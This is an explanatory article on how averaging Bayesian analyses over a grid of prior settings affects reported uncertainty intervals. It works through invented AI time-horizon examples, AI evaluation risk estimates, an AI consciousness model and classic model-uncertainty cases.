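# Reporting uncertainty when estimates are averaged over a grid of prior settings

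## Priors, prior settings and reported intervals

Bayesian statistics estimates an unknown quantity by combining data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values seem plausible before taking the data into account. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are plenty of data, but it can change the estimate considerably when there are few, as is often the case for estimates of what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and how risky they are. Analysts who cannot settle on one prior sometimes repeat the same analysis under several, average the results and publish one interval. Whether a reader should trust that interval depends on what went into it.

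An AI model's time horizon is a convenient example of an unknown quantity for explaining the terms. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the Berkeley research non-profit METR updates as it tests new AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. A horizon of 8 hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI model can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the time horizon exactly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In their definition, p(t) is the probability that the AI model solves a task drawn at random from those that take a human time t. As t grows, p(t) falls, and the time horizon at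 probability q is the value of t at which p(t) = q.

Before testing a new AI model, an assessor already has some idea of its horizon, at least from its predecessors. A prior expresses that idea as probabilities, with one for horizons under 2 hours, another for 2 to 8 hours, and so on. A prior setting is one specific choice of prior, such as a normal curve with a stated centre and width. The likelihood gives, for each possible horizon, the probability that the AI model would have produced the observed test results. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every possible horizon, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution for the horizon given both the prior and the results. The rescaling divides by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior setting gave to the observed results, averaged over all the horizons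 it allowed. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* explain that a value becomes more or less plausible depending on whether it predicted the data better or worse than average.

Priors can come from pilot data, pooled earlier studies or experts, as *Summary Intervals for Model-Based Classification Accuracy and Consistency Indices* notes. In AI testing, public results are an obvious source. The method in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) combines a handful of an AI system's outcomes with a prior centred on public results to predict whether the system will pass a test item. The prior has the weight of two observed outcomes. If it is centred on a 60% success rate and the system passes one item out of four, the estimate is (2 × 0.6 + 1) / (2 + 4), or about 37%. The four outcomes alone would give 25%.

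Some analyses contain a prior that isn't labelled as one. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting program subtracted the square of the curve's slope from the score for matching the data (METR, 2026). This penalty acts as a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero, because it makes steep curves less plausible before any test results are considered.

A posterior is a whole curve, which reports usually summarize with a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* calls it legitimate to read such an interval the way most people would want to, as having a 95% chance of containing the unknown value. A confidence interval looks the same but comes from the frequentist tradition, which doesn't use priors, and its 95% describes the procedure. If an assessor repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh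 samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. The theory gives no probability that any particular computed interval contains it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the usual misreading to a confusion between what the assessor knows before seeing the data and what she knows after, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misreadings common even among people with long experience. METR's published ranges are confidence intervals, which it computes by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has and refitting the curve each time.

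The credible interval has a more natural reading, but its 95% holds only for someone who accepts the prior. Two assessors with the same data and different priors can therefore report different 95% intervals.

### Why AI assessors need priors

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so test suites have few tasks long enough to measure the strongest AI models. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took humans an estimated 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31. No task ran past 30 hours. METR warned on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though in the full title of the update, *AI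 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An assessor who estimates horizons beyond the longest tasks relies on the assumed shape of the curve and on prior belief.

A trend in time horizons has one data point per AI model, and the version 1.1 data contained only 11 models that had set a record when they came out. More tasks would make each point more precise but would not increase the number of points.

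The problem is worse for risk estimates, because the event of interest may never have happened. If an AI system completes 20 test runs without a harmful incident, the observed rate p is zero. The textbook standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is then also zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out the same collapse for small AI benchmarks on which a system gets every question right or every question wrong. Their Bayesian remedy starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. With 20 clean runs, this gives a 95% credible interval from about 0.1% to 16%. A prior centred on 1%, with as much weight as about a hundred earlier runs, gives an interval from about 0.02% to 3% for the same 20 runs. Changing the prior alone therefore lowers the upper end by a factor of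 about five.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, avoids that problem without a prior. This frequentist formula gives 0% to 16% in the same case. Their argument for Bayesian methods is mostly about harder designs, such as questions that come in related groups, where ready-made frequentist formulas are scarce. In their supporting simulations with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Bayesian ones came close to their target. In the simplest of these simulations, though, the true rates came from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees good average coverage. An appendix tries other sources for the true rates. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, says that credible intervals cover adequately when the analyst can specify appropriate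 priors, but for a frontier AI model, which priors are appropriate is often in dispute.

### An invented example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. An assessor wants to estimate the 50% time horizon of a new AI model. She works with x, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours, so adding 1 to x doubles the horizon: x = 1 stands for 2 hours, x = 3 for 8 hours, and x = 5 for 32 hours. The tests alone give an estimate of x = 3 with a standard error of 1. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, which here comes from which tasks happened to be in the suite. An error of one doubling is large but plausible. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the older suite, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings. On version 1.1 it ran from 170 to 729 minutes,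 or roughly 0.5 doublings.

The assessor can choose from three normal priors, each with standard deviation 1. The low setting is centred at x = 1 (2 hours), the middle setting at x = 3 (8 hours) and the high setting at x = 5 (32 hours). The low setting might reflect the view of someone who thinks the new AI model is a minor refresh, the middle setting that of someone who extends last year's trend, and the high setting that of someone who has heard about a much larger training run.

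Take the low setting and work the update by hand. A normal curve with standard deviation 1 has a relative height of e^(−d²/2) at distance d from its centre. At 2 hours (x = 1) the prior is at its peak, 1, but the tests' curve is two steps from its own centre and has a height of only 0.135, so the product is 0.135. At 8 hours (x = 3) the roles swap and the product is again 0.135. At 4 hours (x = 2) both curves have a height of 0.607 and the product is 0.368, nearly three times as much. The compromise wins. The algebra gives the same answer for every x at once:

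(x − 1)² + (x − 3)² = 2(x − 2)² + 2

Halving this and putting it back in the exponent turns the product of the two curves into e^(−(x − 2)²) times a constant. Rescaling removes the constant and leaves a normal curve with centre 2 and variance 0.5 (the variance is the standard deviation squared).

When the prior and likelihood are both normal, each gets a weight of one over its variance. The posterior mean is the weighted average of the prior's centre and the tests' estimate, and the posterior variance is one over the sum of the weights. Here both weights are 1, so the mean is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the variance is 1/2. A 95% credible interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, which is 1.96 × √0.5, or about 1.39 doublings.

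| Prior setting | Prior centre | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 (2 hours) | 2 (4 hours) | 0.5 | about 1.5 to 10 hours |
| Middle | 3 (8 hours) | 3 (8 hours) | 0.5 | about 3 to 21 hours |
| High | 5 (32 hours) | 4 (16 hours) | 0.5 | about 6 to 42 hours |

The tests alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 31 hours. A flat prior, one that favours no value of x over another, would give the same numbers because it leaves the posterior identical in shape to the likelihood, as *Bayesian evaluation of behavior change interventions* explains. The middle setting gives an interval with the same centre but a noticeably narrower range. The narrowing comes entirely from the prior, which has counted for as much as the whole test suite. The narrower interval is justified if the assessor really did know that much beforehand, but not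 if she put the centre at 8 hours because it seemed a sensible round number.

The posterior variance is the same under the low and middle settings, even though the prior and the tests were two doublings apart under the low setting and agreed exactly under the middle one. This is because the variance formula depends on the widths of the prior and test curves, not on the distance between them. A reader shown only the interval from 1.5 to 10 hours therefore could not tell that the prior and the tests disagreed.

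### What a grid can vary

The low, middle and high settings form a small grid of prior settings, a finite list under which the assessor repeats one analysis. Medical statistics also uses grids. *A practical guide to adopting Bayesian analyses in clinical research* sets four priors on a single treatment effect, including a sceptical one that concentrates on small effects and an optimistic one. An assessor can also assign probabilities to the settings themselves, for example one third each to the centres 1, 3 and 5. That distribution is a hyperprior, and averaging a grid into one interval requires a hyperprior or weights that serve the same purpose. A hyperprior need not be limited to a short list of settings. In one of their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues place a prior on the success rate for each group of questions, then place hyperpriors on the two numbers that determine that prior,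 the overall success rate and how tightly the groups cluster around it.

Many of the robustness checks that AI assessors publish vary something other than the prior, such as the statistical model's form or the data included. Nguyen and Fithian varied the form by fitting four statistical models to METR's results for the same 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Two used a logistic curve, in which difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and the other two let it rise unevenly. METR tried a similar range of curves on Claude Opus 4.6, and that AI model's 50% horizon moved by a factor of about 1.5. METR also varied the data by keeping the curve and dropping the publicly available tasks, which cut the same AI model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, varies the data too. It prepares its capability data in four ways before fitting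 a trend, once with only the AI models that set a record on release and once with the main numbered releases of three developers.

Strictly, only a change of prior counts as a change of prior setting. When only the prior varies, the likelihood stays fixed. In the invented example, the tests contribute an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 under every setting, so the prior alone accounts for the gap between posterior means of 4 and 16 hours. Using a different curve, or removing the public tasks from the suite, would change what the tests contribute, and an average over such variants would mix disagreement about prior beliefs with disagreement about evidence. Marginal likelihoods, which measure how well each prior setting predicted the data, can be compared only between analyses that used the same data.

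The boundary between changing a prior and changing the form of the curve is less clear in practice than in the definition. One of METR's alternative fits gives all AI models a common slope, which looks like a new form for the curve but is also the limiting case of a prior. METR arrived at it by using a narrower and narrower prior to pull each AI model's slope towards the average, and the slopes become equal when the prior's width reaches zero.

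Assessors can arrive at more than one defensible range even without an explicit grid. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's AI models now improve than they used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate for the company's own benchmark index, 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also gives METR's wider range for the true figure, 1.3 to 3. This range is presumably wider to account for uncertainty that the index scores cannot resolve, such as whether easily checked tasks overstate the improvement.

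In the invented example, the candidate intervals lie further apart, and the assessor has to decide which one, if any, to publish. She could report 3 to 21 hours from the middle setting, 2 to 31 hours from the tests alone, some average over the three settings, or the full span of the three credible intervals, 1.5 to 42 hours. Each follows correctly from its own assumptions.

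## Whether averaging over priors widens an interval without adding information

An assessor who cannot choose between the low, middle and high settings may average the three posteriors, giving each a weight of one third, and read a single 95% interval off the result. Statisticians call this average a linear pool or mixture. In the invented example, its interval runs from about 2 to 33 hours. The middle setting alone gave 3 to 21 hours, and the tests with no prior gave 2 to 31, so averaging over three priors produced a slightly wider interval than using none.

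A sceptical reader might object to her interval with this argument:

1. Every setting uses the same data.
2. Averaging adds the between-setting variance (how much the posterior means differ from one setting to another) to the within-setting variance (the average of the separate posterior variances).
3. The between-setting variance depends on how far apart the assessor placed the settings.
4. So the added width says nothing new about the quantity.

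Slez (2019), in *The Difference Between Instability and Uncertainty*, made a related criticism of a method by Young and Holsteen that gives every statistical model in a collection the same weight, however well it fits. Using simulations and real examples, Slez argued that the method confuses numerical variation with statistical uncertainty and so tends to overstate the uncertainty. He objected to equal weighting but did not object to averages that favour better-fitting models. The sceptical reader's argument is broader, because it would apply to any weights the assessor chose before seeing the results.

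### The same tests under every setting

When only the prior varies, all three posteriors use the same data and share one likelihood. Averaging them therefore doesn't bring the gain in precision that comes from averaging independent estimates. If three independent test suites had each produced an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.5, their average would have a variance of 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The assessor gets no such gain, because an unlucky draw of tasks pulls all three of her posterior means in the same direction. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, adds that a combined forecast is less uncertain than its inputs only if all the inputs are assumed to be unbiased, which cannot be true of priors centred on 2, 8 and 32 hours.

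The priors may still reflect different background information. For example, the middle setting might be based on last year's trend and the high one on news of a larger training run. If both are genuine evidence, the distance between the two posteriors shows a conflict between them that a reader might want to know about. But the distance reflects only the assessor's choice if she picked 2 and 32 hours because they are a factor of four below and above 8.

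### How the variances add up

The claim that averaging adds one variance to another follows from a short calculation. Suppose setting i has weight wᵢ, posterior mean mᵢ and posterior variance vᵢ. The weights add up to one, and m is the weighted average of the means. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average squared distance between x and m, and under setting i that distance has two parts:

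x − m = (x − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

Squaring it gives

(x − mᵢ)² + 2(x − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m) + (mᵢ − m)²

Now take the average over the posterior of setting i. The first term becomes vᵢ, by the definition of a variance. The middle term vanishes, because x equals mᵢ on average. The last term does not contain x, so it stays as it is. Taking the weighted average over the settings gives the law of total variance:

total variance = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

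The first sum is the within-setting variance and the second is the between-setting variance. In the invented example, all three posteriors have a variance of 0.5, so the within-setting variance is 0.5. The posterior means are 2, 3 and 4 and their average is 3, so the between-setting variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.667. The total is 1.167, and 57% of it is between-setting variance.

A total variance of 1.167 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.08 doublings, which for a normal curve would give a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 35 hours. The mixture of three curves has slightly thinner tails than a normal curve, so its 95% interval is a little narrower, from just under 2 hours to just under 33.

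Comparing the two sums shows how much the choice of setting matters. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) interprets the same comparison for averages over statistical models. When the within part is much larger, it hardly matters which of the well-supported models the analyst uses. When the between part is larger, the choice of model matters more than the uncertainty left within each one. By that interpretation, the assessor's choice of prior setting in the invented example matters more than the uncertainty that remains after she has chosen.

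### What determines the between-setting variance

Moving a prior's centre by one doubling moves the posterior mean by less than one doubling, because the tests hold it back. Call the fraction s. It equals the prior's share of the total weight, which is 1/2 in the example. When all the settings have the same width,

between-setting variance = s² × variance of the prior centres

The centres 1, 3 and 5 have a variance of 8/3, and multiplying this by (1/2)² gives the 0.667 found above. The assessor fully controls the variance of the centres but only partly controls s, which also depends on how much data the tests supply.

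In every row of the table, the middle setting is 8 hours and each prior has a standard deviation of 1. The first three rows differ only in the spacing of the outer settings. The last row has the original spacing but ten times as much test data with the same estimate, which cuts the variance of the test estimate from 1 to 0.1.

| Outer prior centres | Test data | Within-setting variance | Between-setting variance | Grid's share of the total | 95% interval |
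|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 hours | original | 0.5 | 0.167 | 25% | about 3 to 24 hours |
| 2 and 32 hours | original | 0.5 | 0.667 | 57% | about 2 to 33 hours |
| 1 and 64 hours | original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | about 1.4 to 46 hours |
| 2 and 32 hours | ten times as much | 0.091 | 0.022 | 20% | about 5 to 13 hours |

The first three rows support the sceptic. The same test results give an upper end of 24, 33 or 46 hours, depending on two numbers the assessor chose before she began. An assessor who wanted to look cautious or precise could space the grid to get a wider or narrower interval.

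The argument leaves out that the between-setting variance depends on the data as well as on the spacing, as the last row shows. With n times the original data, s is 1/(n + 1). The within-setting variance falls in proportion to s, and the between-setting variance falls in proportion to s². The total in the last row is 0.113, about a tenth of its original value. With a hundred times the data, the between-setting share of the total would be under 3%. A large share is therefore a sign that the tests were too weak to outweigh the priors.

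### When averaging narrows the interval

Averaging over priors does not always widen an interval, though people who make the complaint often assume it does. By the law of total variance, the total variance is never smaller than the average of the separate variances, but it can easily be smaller than the largest of them.

Suppose the assessor is sure that the prior should be centred at 8 hours (x = 3) but unsure how wide it should be. She tries standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, which give the priors weights of 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/4 = 0.25. Adding the tests' weight of 1 gives 5 and 1.25, so the posterior variances are 0.2 and 0.8. Both posterior means are 3, so the between-setting variance is zero and the averaged posterior has a variance of 0.5. The narrow prior gives an interval of about 4 to 15 hours, the wide prior about 2 to 27, and the average about 3 to 22. An assessor who started with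 the wide prior and then averaged in the narrow one would have narrowed her published range without any new data.

Adding settings to the original grid can also narrow the interval. The expanded grid could use each of the centres 1, 3 and 5 twice, once with a standard deviation of 1 and once with a standard deviation of 2. The vaguer priors have less influence, so their posterior means are 2.6, 3 and 3.4, each with a variance of 0.8. Over all six settings, the within-setting variance rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but the between-setting variance falls from 0.667 to 0.387. The total drops from 1.167 to 1.037, and the interval shrinks slightly to about 2 to 31 hours.

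A grid like this varies both the centre and the width of the prior. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) applies the law of total variance repeatedly to such cases, so that each of the analyst's choices gets its own term. If the six settings are split by width first, width accounts for none of the 0.387, because the posterior means average 3 under both the narrow and the wide priors. If they are split by centre first, width accounts for 0.06. The order changes how much of the total is attributed to each choice, but not the total itself.

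Draper mentions an example from outside the grid setting. Ronald Fisher analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights assuming normally distributed errors. George Box and George Tiao later reanalysed them using a family of error distributions that included the normal. They started with more uncertainty than Fisher did, but such an analysis can end with less uncertainty about the average difference in height.

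The complaint about extra width therefore applies only when the prior settings produce intervals with different centres and the data are too weak to bring those centres together. This is common when there are few long tasks on which to test a new AI model.

### The case for averaging anyway

If the assessor doesn't know whether the new AI model is a minor refresh or the product of a much larger training run, her uncertainty about its horizon includes that doubt, and a hyperprior expresses it as probabilities. Publishing only the middle setting still implies a hyperprior, one that puts all its probability on that setting. Draper makes this point about statistical models. Analysts commonly search the data for a model that fits, then proceed as if it were certainly correct, which sets the between-model part of the variance to zero. He thinks this is often a mistake and usually makes the interval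 too narrow.

Draper's reanalysis of the Challenger disaster shows how even careful people can leave out uncertainty about the choice of model. The space shuttle exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Dalal and colleagues had fitted one curve to the data from those flights and estimated the probability of seal erosion at 31°F, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1. Draper averaged over six statistical models, five of which were almost indistinguishable at the temperatures of the earlier flights but diverged at 31°F. The variance within models was 0.0338 and the variance between them was 0.0135, about 30% of the total, and the interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. The original curve fitted the data well, but other curves fitted just as well and gave different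 answers at 31°F, where there were no data. An assessor who estimates a time horizon beyond the longest task in the suite faces the same difficulty.

Draper varied the form of the statistical model, so his between-model variance includes disagreement about how to interpret the evidence, which a grid of priors leaves out. He also used the data to adjust the weights. The model with no temperature effect, for example, received a weight of only 0.5%, so it widened his interval far less than it would have with equal weighting.

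The practical argument, made by Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987) in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, is that analysts should carry doubts of this kind through to their conclusions so that decision-makers can judge how much to hedge. Someone who plans safeguards around a horizon of at most 21 hours will plan differently if 33 hours is a real possibility, regardless of where the extra 12 hours came from.

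### Doubt about the prior in an AI consciousness estimate

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports an interval that reflects only uncertainty about the prior. The paper sets out a way to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. It sorts theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether they focus on behaviour (Level 1), computation (Level 2), physical causal structure (Level 3), how an organism maintains itself (Level 4), or how it interacts with its environment (Level 5). An assessor marks which of 37 indicators a system shows. For each level, a Bayesian network then gives the probability that the system has what theories at that level require. The overall figure is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how much the assessor believes in each level.

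The network starts from a prior probability at Level 5. The accompanying online tool draws that prior repeatedly from a distribution of possible values, called a hyperprior, so each draw is in effect one prior setting. It runs each draw through the network with the same indicators and the same strength of evidence for each indicator, then displays the narrowest range that contains 89% of the results. For an example system in which about half the indicators, chosen at random, are present, the overall probability is 0.294 and the interval around it is visible. In the paper's other examples, the evidence is stronger and the interval is too narrow to see. Chandaria and colleagues call the interval "a feature" because a single number would hide the uncertainty about the prior.

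The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why strong evidence narrows the interval. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With hypothetical priors of 5% and 30%, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives posteriors of 98.1% and 99.8%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to less than 2. A ratio of 1 in 1,000 brings both posteriors close to zero. But a ratio of 3 gives 14% and 56%, which widens the gap to about 43 points. Modest evidence can therefore make the interval wider than it was before the evidence was considered.

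The narrowing also differs from that in the time-horizon example, where more data brought the posterior means together. Here the odds from the two priors differ by a factor of about eight both before and after the evidence. Near zero, that factor is the difference between 0.005% and 0.04%, which is too small to see on a scale from 0 to 1 but could still matter to someone deciding about millions of copies of a system.

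The structure of the network narrows the interval too. Under the paper's default settings, a system that has what Level 5 requires has an 80% chance of having what Level 4 requires, and a system that lacks it has a 20% chance. The same percentages apply at each further step. Before the assessor marks any indicators, a prior range of 5% to 30% at Level 5 becomes 23% to 38% at Level 4 and about 44% to 47% by Level 1. An assessor who thinks behaviour is what counts will therefore see little uncertainty from the prior, largely because the tool applies the prior range at the other end of the chain.

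The displayed interval leaves out larger disagreements, so it does not show the whole uncertainty. With equal belief in the five levels, a generous reading of the indicators for current large language models gives 0.397 and a sceptical reading gives 0.005. Moving most of the belief to behaviour and computation raises the generous figure to 0.793, while moving most of it to Levels 4 and 5 lowers that figure to 0.099. Chandaria and colleagues report these differences and warn against treating them as an established range for the probability of consciousness.

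For a yes-or-no question, averaging over priors gives the same total variance as a single setting that gives the average probability. If one setting gives a probability of 10% and another gives 50%, their equal average is 30%. The within-setting variance is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.17 and the between-setting variance is 0.04, for a total of 0.21. A single setting that gave 30% would also have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Likewise, a full Bayesian calculation for one system gives the same final probability whether the assessor uses a hyperprior or a single prior set at the hyperprior's mean. The displayed interval shows how unsure the assessor was about the starting point, but it doesn't change the probability she should act on.

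*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), from an earlier project on which the paper builds, handles the same doubt more cautiously. It describes the choice of prior as often contentious, uses 1/6 for every system and tests how the results change with other values. It treats the direction and size of the evidence as more robust than the final probabilities. For large language models from 2024, Chandaria and colleagues report that the median probability fell from 0.17 to 0.08, which cuts the odds by a little more than half. Someone who began at 50% and accepted the same evidence would end near 30%. The evidence counts against consciousness from either starting point, but the final probabilities are far apart.

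### Three meanings of "information"

Whether averaging over priors adds information depends on what the reader wants to learn. If information means data about the quantity being estimated, averaging adds none, because the test results give the same likelihood under every prior. The upper end of the interval rises from 21 hours to 33 even though the AI model has not passed or failed any additional tasks.

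Averaging over priors can add information in another sense, by disclosing what the assessor doubts, if the grid represents doubts she actually has. A grid she set up for convenience discloses little, however wide the resulting interval. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) treats each set of modelling choices as producing only a model of the assessor's judgements, and examines how the whole collection of analyses relates to what she believes.

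Even with a grid chosen honestly, readers can't see from the interval alone how much the priors disagreed. The assessor's interval of 2 to 33 hours is almost the same as the 2 to 31 hours from the tests with no prior, although disagreement between priors contributed more than half of the variance behind the assessor's interval. Draper thought that readers needed at least the separate distributions and their weights to decide for themselves whether the combined result was sensible.

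In the remaining, practical sense, an interval is more informative if it contains the truth as often as its stated level implies. The table shows how often each kind of 95% interval would contain the true horizon if the assessor repeated the tests many times, with new chance errors of the same typical size, and recomputed her intervals each time.

| True horizon | Middle setting | Equal average of three settings | Tests alone |
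|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 32 hours | 78% | 98% | 95% |
| 64 hours | 41% | 85% | 95% |
| 128 hours | 11% | 52% | 95% |

Averaging protects the assessor against picking the wrong setting. If the true horizon is 32 hours, the interval from the middle setting misses it more than a fifth of the time, while the averaged interval almost never does. If the true horizons of many AI models followed her hyperprior, with a third drawn from each of the three priors, the middle setting's interval would cover 79% of them and the averaged interval 95%. Averaging protects her less when the true horizon lies beyond the settings she considered.

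Draper's other main example shows how that can happen. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios to forecast oil prices. Averaging the forecasts for 1986 under the main scenario gave about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper then included all twelve scenarios and an allowance for prediction error, which he had to choose himself because the group had not assessed it. The 90% range became $20 to $92. Most of the added width was at the top, because two of the scenarios assumed a sudden drop in production capacity. He argued that $13 was at least no longer out of the question, and asked which was worse, "widening the bands now, or missing the truth later". The wider range still missed the actual price, although one forecast cannot settle how well the method works in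 general.

The table's last column weakens the case for averaging. The interval from the tests alone covers the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is, and is slightly shorter than the averaged interval, at 3.9 doublings from end to end against 4.1. Averaging corrects the overconfidence of a single prior, but the assessor could have avoided it by using no prior. Averaging is inefficient partly because the weights stay at one third whatever the test results. If the tests had pointed to 64 hours, the setting centred on 2 hours would still have had the same weight as the one centred on 32.

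## How much weight each prior setting should get

An assessor who finds some settings more plausible than others could replace equal weights with unequal ones chosen by judgement, or she could use the data to adjust them. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each starting weight by the setting's marginal likelihood, so settings that predicted the results well gain weight. Stacking uses no starting weights and chooses those that best predict data held back from the fitting.

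Equal weights are a judgement too, even though they look neutral. Giving the high setting a third of the weight means assigning a one-in-three chance that news of a larger training run is the right guide to the new AI model's horizon. An assessor who judges the weights for herself has to decide what she believes, though two assessors will rarely choose the same ones.

An analyst who assigns weights to the prior settings before the tests should update them once the results are in. If she chose the weights after looking at the results, they already reflect that evidence, and updating them would count it twice.

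### Why the data should change the weights

Suppose setting i has starting weight wᵢ and prior pᵢ(x). The weighted average Σ wᵢpᵢ(x) is itself a prior, known as a mixture prior, and Bayes' rule applies to it as to any other. Multiplying it by the likelihood L(x) gives

L(x) × Σ wᵢpᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢL(x)pᵢ(x)

Under setting i alone, the posterior is qᵢ(x) = L(x)pᵢ(x)/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the marginal likelihood. So L(x)pᵢ(x) equals Zᵢqᵢ(x), and after rescaling

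posterior = Σ wᵢZᵢqᵢ(x) / Σ wᵢZᵢ

When the prior is a mixture, the posterior is a mixture of the separate posteriors from each prior setting. Each posterior's weight is proportional to its setting's starting weight times the marginal likelihood under that setting.

Under each setting in the invented example, the test estimate has a normal distribution around that setting's centre, with a variance of 1 from the prior plus 1 from chance error in the tests. The setting's marginal likelihood is the height of this distribution at the observed estimate, which is proportional to e^(−d²/4) when the estimate is d doublings from the centre. The observed estimate was at the middle setting's centre and two doublings from the other two centres, so the relative marginal likelihoods are 1 for the middle setting and e^(−1), or 0.37, for each of the others.

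| Prior setting | Relative marginal likelihood | Updated weight, starting from thirds | Starting weight implied by final thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

With the updated weights, the 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 29 hours, compared with 2 to 33 for the equal average.

The last column reverses the derivation to find the starting weights implied by the final ones. If the assessor keeps her weights at wᵢ after seeing the data and publishes Σ wᵢqᵢ(x), the only prior that gives this result by Bayes' rule has starting weights proportional to wᵢ/Zᵢ, because multiplying those by the marginal likelihood Zᵢ gives wᵢ again. Dividing by Zᵢ favours the settings that predicted the data worst. To end with equal weights, she would have had to consider the middle setting the least plausible of the three before seeing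 the data.

The implied starting weights also depend on how the tests come out. If the tests had pointed to 64 hours, final weights of a third each would imply that she had started 98% sure of the low setting, which fits those results worst. Starting with a third each and updating on those results would instead leave the low setting with 0.2% and the high setting with 88%. No prior she could have written down in advance gives equal final weights for every possible result.

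Updating the weights improves the interval's coverage where the equal average did worst. When the true horizon is 128 hours, the updated interval contains it 76% of the time, up from 52%. At 64 hours, coverage rises from 85% to 93%. At 8 and 32 hours, it is 96% and 97%, close to the stated level. The updated interval is also always narrower than the equal-average interval.

Updating the weights also makes the assessor much less able to widen the interval by spreading out the grid. Moving the outer settings to 1 and 64 hours raised the upper end of the interval from 33 to 46 hours with equal weights, but raises it only from 29 to 31 hours with updated weights, because the outer settings lose weight as they move away from the data.

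Medical statisticians use the same calculation to decide how much to trust evidence from a different group of patients. Röver, Wandel and Friede (2018), in *Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis*, looked at triptans, a class of migraine drugs, which had 20 studies in adolescents but only 3 in younger children. The children's studies alone gave an odds ratio for headache relief of 1.74, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 4.46, which includes 1 (no effect). Röver, Wandel and Friede gave half the starting weight to a prior built from the adolescent studies and half to a vague prior. The children's results were 5.1 times as probable under the adolescent prior, so its weight rose from 0.5 to 0.837. The combined estimate was 1.40, with an interval of 1.003 to 2.40.

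### The penalty on vague priors

A common objection to updating is that marginal likelihood penalises vague priors severely. A vague prior spreads its probability over so many values that it gives little to any particular result. If two priors are both centred on the test estimate, with standard deviations of 1 and 100 doublings, the narrow prior's marginal likelihood is √(10,001/2) times the vague one's, or about 70 to 1. Even a narrow prior centred on 128 hours, four doublings above the test estimate, would get slightly more weight than the vague prior centred on the estimate itself.

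The size of the penalty depends on a number that analysts often choose carelessly. Raising the vague prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 leaves its posterior practically unchanged but cuts its weight by another factor of ten. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. According to *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017), features of this kind are hard to spot because they don't show up in the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes an extreme case, Bartlett's paradox, in which an analyst compares "no effect" with "some effect" and makes the prior on the effect so vague that the comparison favors "no effect" whatever the data.

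Röver and colleagues point out that widening the vague prior to be cautious can therefore make the analysis less cautious. In the migraine example, doubling the vague prior's standard deviation would roughly double the ratio of 5.1 and raise the weight on the adolescent evidence to about 0.9.

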